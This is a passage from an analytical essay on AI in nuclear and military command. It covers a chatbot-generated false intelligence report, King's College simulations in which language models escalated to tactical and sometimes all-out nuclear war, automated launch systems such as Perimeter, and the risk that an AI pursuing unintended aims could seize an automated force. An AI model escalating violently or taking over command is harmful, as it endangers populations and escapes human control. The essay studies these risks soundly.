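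One anonymous source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's judgment, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The Pentagon declined to comment, and CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying. The evidence that a false report nearly led to a boarding is much stronger than the evidence that the boarding would have led to war.

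The episode has the same structure as an authorized launch on a false warning, although no nuclear weapon was involved. The people preparing the operation were following the chain of command, so a rule against unauthorized action would not have stopped them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the whole episode happened under direct human supervision. Petrov knew he was looking at a machine's output and could question it, but the officers who received the ship report saw a standard document and had no obvious reason to suspect a chatbot's mistake. They did have time to check the report again, which a leader facing a missile warning may not have.

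Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes this problem worse because it is easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

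Simulations at King's College London tested how language models respond to a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

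On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked these on a scale up to 1,000, but the models received only verbal descriptions. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made the move more extreme. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

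At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, such as alerts and threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated less extreme moves by GPT-5.2 to all-out war twice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The 95 percent in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is a different result, the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signaling.

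The scoring rules partly explain the high rate of nuclear use. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring still rewarded their use. No people played under the same rules, so the results don't show whether people would have been more restrained. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the scenarios cover a small share of possible crises and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, which has since happened.

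He also considers whether the Cold War details pushed the models toward nuclear use. The models played both roles and behaved very differently from one another when given the same descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions did not determine their choices. These differences do not resolve the objection about scoring, because every model faced the same reward for escalation.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, a difference the scoring rules can't easily explain. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a missile warning imposes an extreme deadline, and a model that gives cautious advice in a test without a deadline may not do so with minutes left.

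The models also made bad forecasts in games with deadlines. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would mobilize its conventional forces on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another, Claude was close to victory and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Both losing models had noted signs of danger but still predicted too much restraint.

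### Whether AI should advise leaders

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, cites the King's result and agrees that no state should let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He heads a national security center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and wants the Pentagon to use AI to forecast how an enemy would react. In his example, planners ask what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might give a 68 percent chance of conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input among several. Peters argues that it is irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict such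 reactions better than people can.

It would be very hard to find out whether AI can forecast nuclear use accurately. People can check a weather forecaster's 10 percent predictions against hundreds of later days, but as Payne notes, no crisis between great powers has ever led to nuclear use, so there is almost nothing to check a nuclear forecast against. If a model put the chance of a strike on Guam at 10 percent and the real chance were 30 percent, nobody could tell from the record that the model was wrong, yet the difference might decide whether a president approved a proposed attack. Peters could fairly reply that human advisers have no better record to learn from. However, a model's "10 percent" is easier to mistake for a measurement, because human advisers' guesses usually sound like guesses.

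This is an example of the false confidence that Shanahan warns about. He and Peters disagree less than it may seem. Shanahan expects AI to be useful in warhead safety and accepts that it could improve early warning, and both want humans to make the decision. But Peters's proposal works only if leaders can weigh the forecast against other evidence. If similar models also helped write the intelligence reports and the threat assessment, leaders have fewer independent sources than they appear to have. Shanahan judged in 2025 that language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, but analysts also have less reason to check the work of a more reliable model.

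One of his proposals would require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. A similar rule for ordinary intelligence would have told officers from the start that AI had contributed to the ship report, which they learned just before the boarding. The label would be less informative once most reports carried it, which is likely if three million people have the tools. It would be more useful if it also showed which claims came from a model and what evidence supported each one, so that an officer could check the claim about the cargo before any planes took off.

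## Giving machines authority to use force

When an AI system only writes reports or forecasts, a person still gives the order to fire. A government could instead let a machine launch weapons under conditions set in advance. This is a kind of predelegation in which the authority goes to a machine instead of a general.

A general might ignore the conditions attached to his authority. A simple program would apply them as written, even when a person would see that something looked wrong. Feaver and Geers point out that leaders can only dimly imagine the situations in which commanders would need advance authority, so the instructions have to leave some room for interpretation, which is undesirable with nuclear weapons. A program built on fixed rules cannot interpret its instructions, and although a modern AI model could, leaders would not know beforehand how it would do so.

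### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, during the Cold War. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe it in *Delegating Destruction*, it worked in four steps:

1. Somebody switched the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a working link to the Soviet leadership.
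4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as killed and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

People therefore acted at the beginning and end of Perimeter's process. The machine determined who had authority to launch, but a launch still required the official in the bunker to use that authority. Perimeter may still be running in some form.

A state that fears decapitation has reason to want such a system, since killing its leaders would no longer prevent retaliation. Perimeter could also make a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusts it can wait for proof of an attack. Its sensors responded to explosions, not missiles in flight, so the false alarm of 1983 could not have triggered the handover. But the handover might have been triggered if a conventional attack had cut the link to Moscow and a Soviet warhead had then exploded by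 accident, since both conditions would have been met. The official in the bunker would have had little way to find out what had happened.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect automation to appeal most to states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. They add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people can control them. Arceneaux's theory predicts conditional control for a government threatened by both invasion and coups. Automated launch seems to offer such a government a way to avoid that compromise, because the weapons could still be launched if the capital were lost, without giving any general the power to fire them.

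Some American writers want a similar system for the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that it would deter a nuclear attack on Washington. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders, especially autocrats, are unlikely ever to hand over such a decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, may order a launch. Such tight control is a good reason to doubt that a living leader would let a computer decide for him. It is a weaker reason to doubt that he would accept a system like Perimeter, which leaves his authority intact until he is dead or out of contact.

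### Whether automated threats work better

A leader might also automate launches to threaten other countries. Attacking a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons would be close to suicidal, so an aggressor's threat to attack is hard to believe. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such standoffs to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system has the same effect, because the risk of retaliation doesn't affect a computer's output unless somebody programs it to.

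They tested this with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

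The first two experiments used members of the public, each of whom read one version. The second dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the effect. The third used Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. The table gives the effect of automating the threat.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
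|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the threat under Putin's control. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported defying Putin, depending on the version.

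The results for MPs are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. Automation made MPs more willing to back down but didn't make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are guesses, and a 9-point difference among 117 MPs is about ten people.

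An earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports how MPs reacted to a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control and 39.1 percent after an automated nuclear threat. Making the threat explicit accounted for nearly all of this increase, but automation accounted for about a third of the total shift toward backing down.

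A real threat would also be harder to believe than the one in the survey. Participants learned from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on, but a real leader would have to prove it and convince his enemies that he would not switch it off at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the threat, but they think even a modest chance that the system is active might frighten an opponent.

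If the leader proved that nobody could stop the system, he would also prove that nobody could stop it after a false alarm. His threat works by giving up protection on the never side of the dilemma. The system also has a much more sensitive trigger than Perimeter, which waited for a nuclear explosion and the loss of the leadership. In the Estonian scenario, aircraft taking off for an exercise might look enough like a deployment to set it off. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them, but they worry that a government might build one anyway.

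### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, President Trump had not rescinded the understanding. Britain and France have made commitments of their own, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, but Russia, which inherited Perimeter, has not.

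The understanding is vague about what human control requires. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), states share no definition of "human control" or of a human in the loop, a person who must decide whether to use force. Perimeter kept a person at the final step, so a government could say that such a system met the requirement. It could even defend a fully automatic version by arguing that a human had chosen the conditions and switched it on. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues more generally that people control military AI mainly when they design it and much less at the moment of decision. Eisenhower's advance instructions rested on similar reasoning, since the president had decided beforehand. A promise of human control therefore rules out automated launch only if it requires a person to decide after the attack has begun.

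In Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This comes closer to excluding a fully automatic launch, but it is one country's statement of policy. It also concentrates on how people carry out the decision, so an authorized launch based on a false warning could still meet the requirement for human action.

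Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America reported that month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes China's account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but being involved in a decision is a weaker requirement than controlling it, since an officer who approves a machine's choice after a glance is still involved. Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to a particular meaning.

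Even a precise text would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could let them examine its launch software and change it the next day. The promises are probably most useful for giving officers and legislators at home a standard to cite when somebody proposes an automated system.

### Cyber attacks and automatic defense

Human control is harder to maintain in the defense of computer networks because an attack can do its damage within seconds. Feaver and Geers argued in 2017 that even predelegation, which gives commanders authority to respond in advance, might be too slow. A Cold War commander with that authority would usually have had enough warning to think before responding, but a network commander may lose data or equipment before gathering any evidence. They concluded that some automation was inevitable and that cyber defense might need to give machines the kind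 of authority that nuclear defense had needed to predelegate to people.

Cyberattacks vary so much that it is difficult to write narrow conditions for delegating authority to respond. Antivirus companies were already collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, and the most advanced attacks use flaws that the defender has never seen. Feaver and Geers therefore expected authority in cyber conflict to be more flexible than nuclear authority and to be delegated further down the chain of command.

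Feaver and Geers wanted to confine delegated authority over cyber operations mostly to defense, partly because retaliation requires knowing who attacked, while blocking an attack does not. Defenders can tell where a ballistic missile came from, but a hacker can work through computers in several other countries. In 2008 the US military found malicious code on the networks of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. It never established for certain who was responsible, but it could still respond by banning removable flash drives worldwide. Most cyber attacks also do much less damage than a nuclear strike, and victims can often reverse the effects, so political leaders have less reason to accept the risks of delegating offensive authority. For the same reason, Feaver and Geers thought that cyber conflict did not yet pose the always/never dilemma.

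The line between defense and offense is not always clear. A defender can discard malicious traffic before it reaches its target, stop the harmful program on the attacking computer, or shut that computer down. Shutting it down could cut off a hospital if the attacker is working through the hospital's server. Feaver and Geers would allow a counterattack on a foreign computer if there were no time to consult anyone and the harm would be irreparable, but they want the attacker firmly identified before any significant retaliation.

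Feaver and Geers also acknowledged a limit to their case for automation. The final step of a cyberattack may take a fraction of a second, but the preparation usually takes much longer and gives defenders several chances to notice it. AI that finds flaws and writes attack code could shorten that preparation and strengthen the argument for automatic defense. Feaver and Geers also warned that the restriction to defense might not last. Cold War predelegation spread from defensive weapons to offensive ones, and they thought this was even more likely to happen with cyber weapons because those weapons are less destructive.

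### Machines that always obey

Automation could create a problem like the nuclear one even without weapons of mass destruction. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes an army as a network in which each level turns a broad order into narrower ones for the level below. An order to take an island eventually becomes an order to steer one ship to a particular place. The system depends on obedience, but subordinates can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A bad order from the top may therefore fail before it reaches the troops.

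Torges argues that this protection disappears as obedient machines replace people. The change begins with drones that follow a crewed aircraft in place of human wingmen. A lead drone can then take over directing the others, so that a human only tells it to suppress the air defenses in an area. If the same thing happens at each higher level, one person may command an entirely automated force. A foreign hacker, an insider staging a coup or an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend could then control the whole force by taking over that one position. The danger grows well before the last human subordinate is gone, because a handful of positions is easier to compromise than a thousand.

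Human independence also carries risks, which weakens the case for preserving it. The freedom that lets an officer refuse an illegal order also lets him start a war on his own, as LeMay said he would. Obedient machines would reduce the risk of unauthorized use of force by subordinates but would also remove a check on bad orders from above.

Torges proposes adapting three kinds of safeguards from nuclear command. The first, which he calls integrity of command, is meant to ensure that a force acts only on genuine orders. Coded authentication and secure communications serve this purpose, but as with permissive action links, a lost code can block a genuine order.

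Containment limits how much of the force one compromised position can reach. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of seizing any given command system. If one system runs the whole force, there is a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. If ten independent systems each run a tenth, the chance of losing at least one rises to almost 10 percent, but the chance of losing more than half the force falls to about 1 in 5 billion. This protection depends on the systems being independent. If all ten run the same software, and an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of finding a flaw that opens every copy, the chance of losing the whole force is at least that high. Dividing command also makes it harder to use the whole force quickly, although it helps the force survive the loss of one headquarters.

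Soundness of command means checking the order itself, even when it is genuine. A force might need approval from more than one authority before acting, or its machines might refuse orders that failed a narrow test, such as legality. These checks address a gap in the never side, which does not guard against terrible orders from a leader who has the right to give them.

Commanders have good reason to accept integrity and containment, because both protect their control from outsiders and faulty machines. Soundness limits the commander's own power, and he usually has to agree to it. A president who wants a quick response can object that a second approval would cause delay, which does weaken the "always" side of the dilemma. He may also want fewer obstacles. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a powerful head of state could push for military AI that puts his commands above legal limits,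 and use it to seize power.

Civilian control, the third part of Feaver's trilemma, complicates the safeguard of having machines refuse illegal orders. A machine that refuses an elected leader's order violates civilian control if the term means obedience to that leader. But if it means that the force serves a lawful government, the refusal may protect civilian control, for example when the leader orders troops to shut down the legislature. Somebody also has to write the test for legality, and a general or a software company that wrote it would gain a veto over elected officials. Requiring approval from a second civilian authority avoids this, but only if that authority is independent of the leader and can act in time.

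### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Armed forces have used nuclear weapons in war only in August 1945, but they use AI constantly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Palantir's Maven system. Armed forces use AI too often for "never" to mean what it means for nuclear weapons. If a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, it will make about one mistake a day. Commanders have to decide what error rate they will accept and how much checking they have time for. An officer who had to approve all 1,000 recommendations in a ten-hour shift would have 36 seconds for each. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an officer who has to approve a thousand recommendations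 in a day is only rubber-stamping them.

The "always" requirement is also less demanding for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. A drone that fails to fire may lose an engagement or get soldiers killed, but the failure rarely deprives a country of its only means of deterrence. Most conventional weapons can therefore be designed to fail safe, and a commander can send a person or another drone when one does.

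Frequent use also makes learning possible. Nobody can test a nuclear warning system against real nuclear attacks, but investigators can compare an AI system's targeting recommendations with what was actually there, measure its errors and withdraw it. This works only if they make those comparisons and count the people killed by mistake. Even then, they would learn little about the failures that concern Torges. A fleet of drones could perform well every day for years with a hidden flaw that lets an intruder take over all of them at once. Daily use would also reveal little about how the drones would respond to an order that nobody has yet given, such as a command to act against the government.

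The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore weak for a single drone but much stronger for a system that controls a large share of a country's forces. Conventional weapons can also create nuclear risks directly. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation by striking infrastructure connected with nuclear arms. A targeting program might classify a radar as an ordinary air-defense site when the radar is also used to detect nuclear attack. Destroying it could convince the other side that a first strike had begun.
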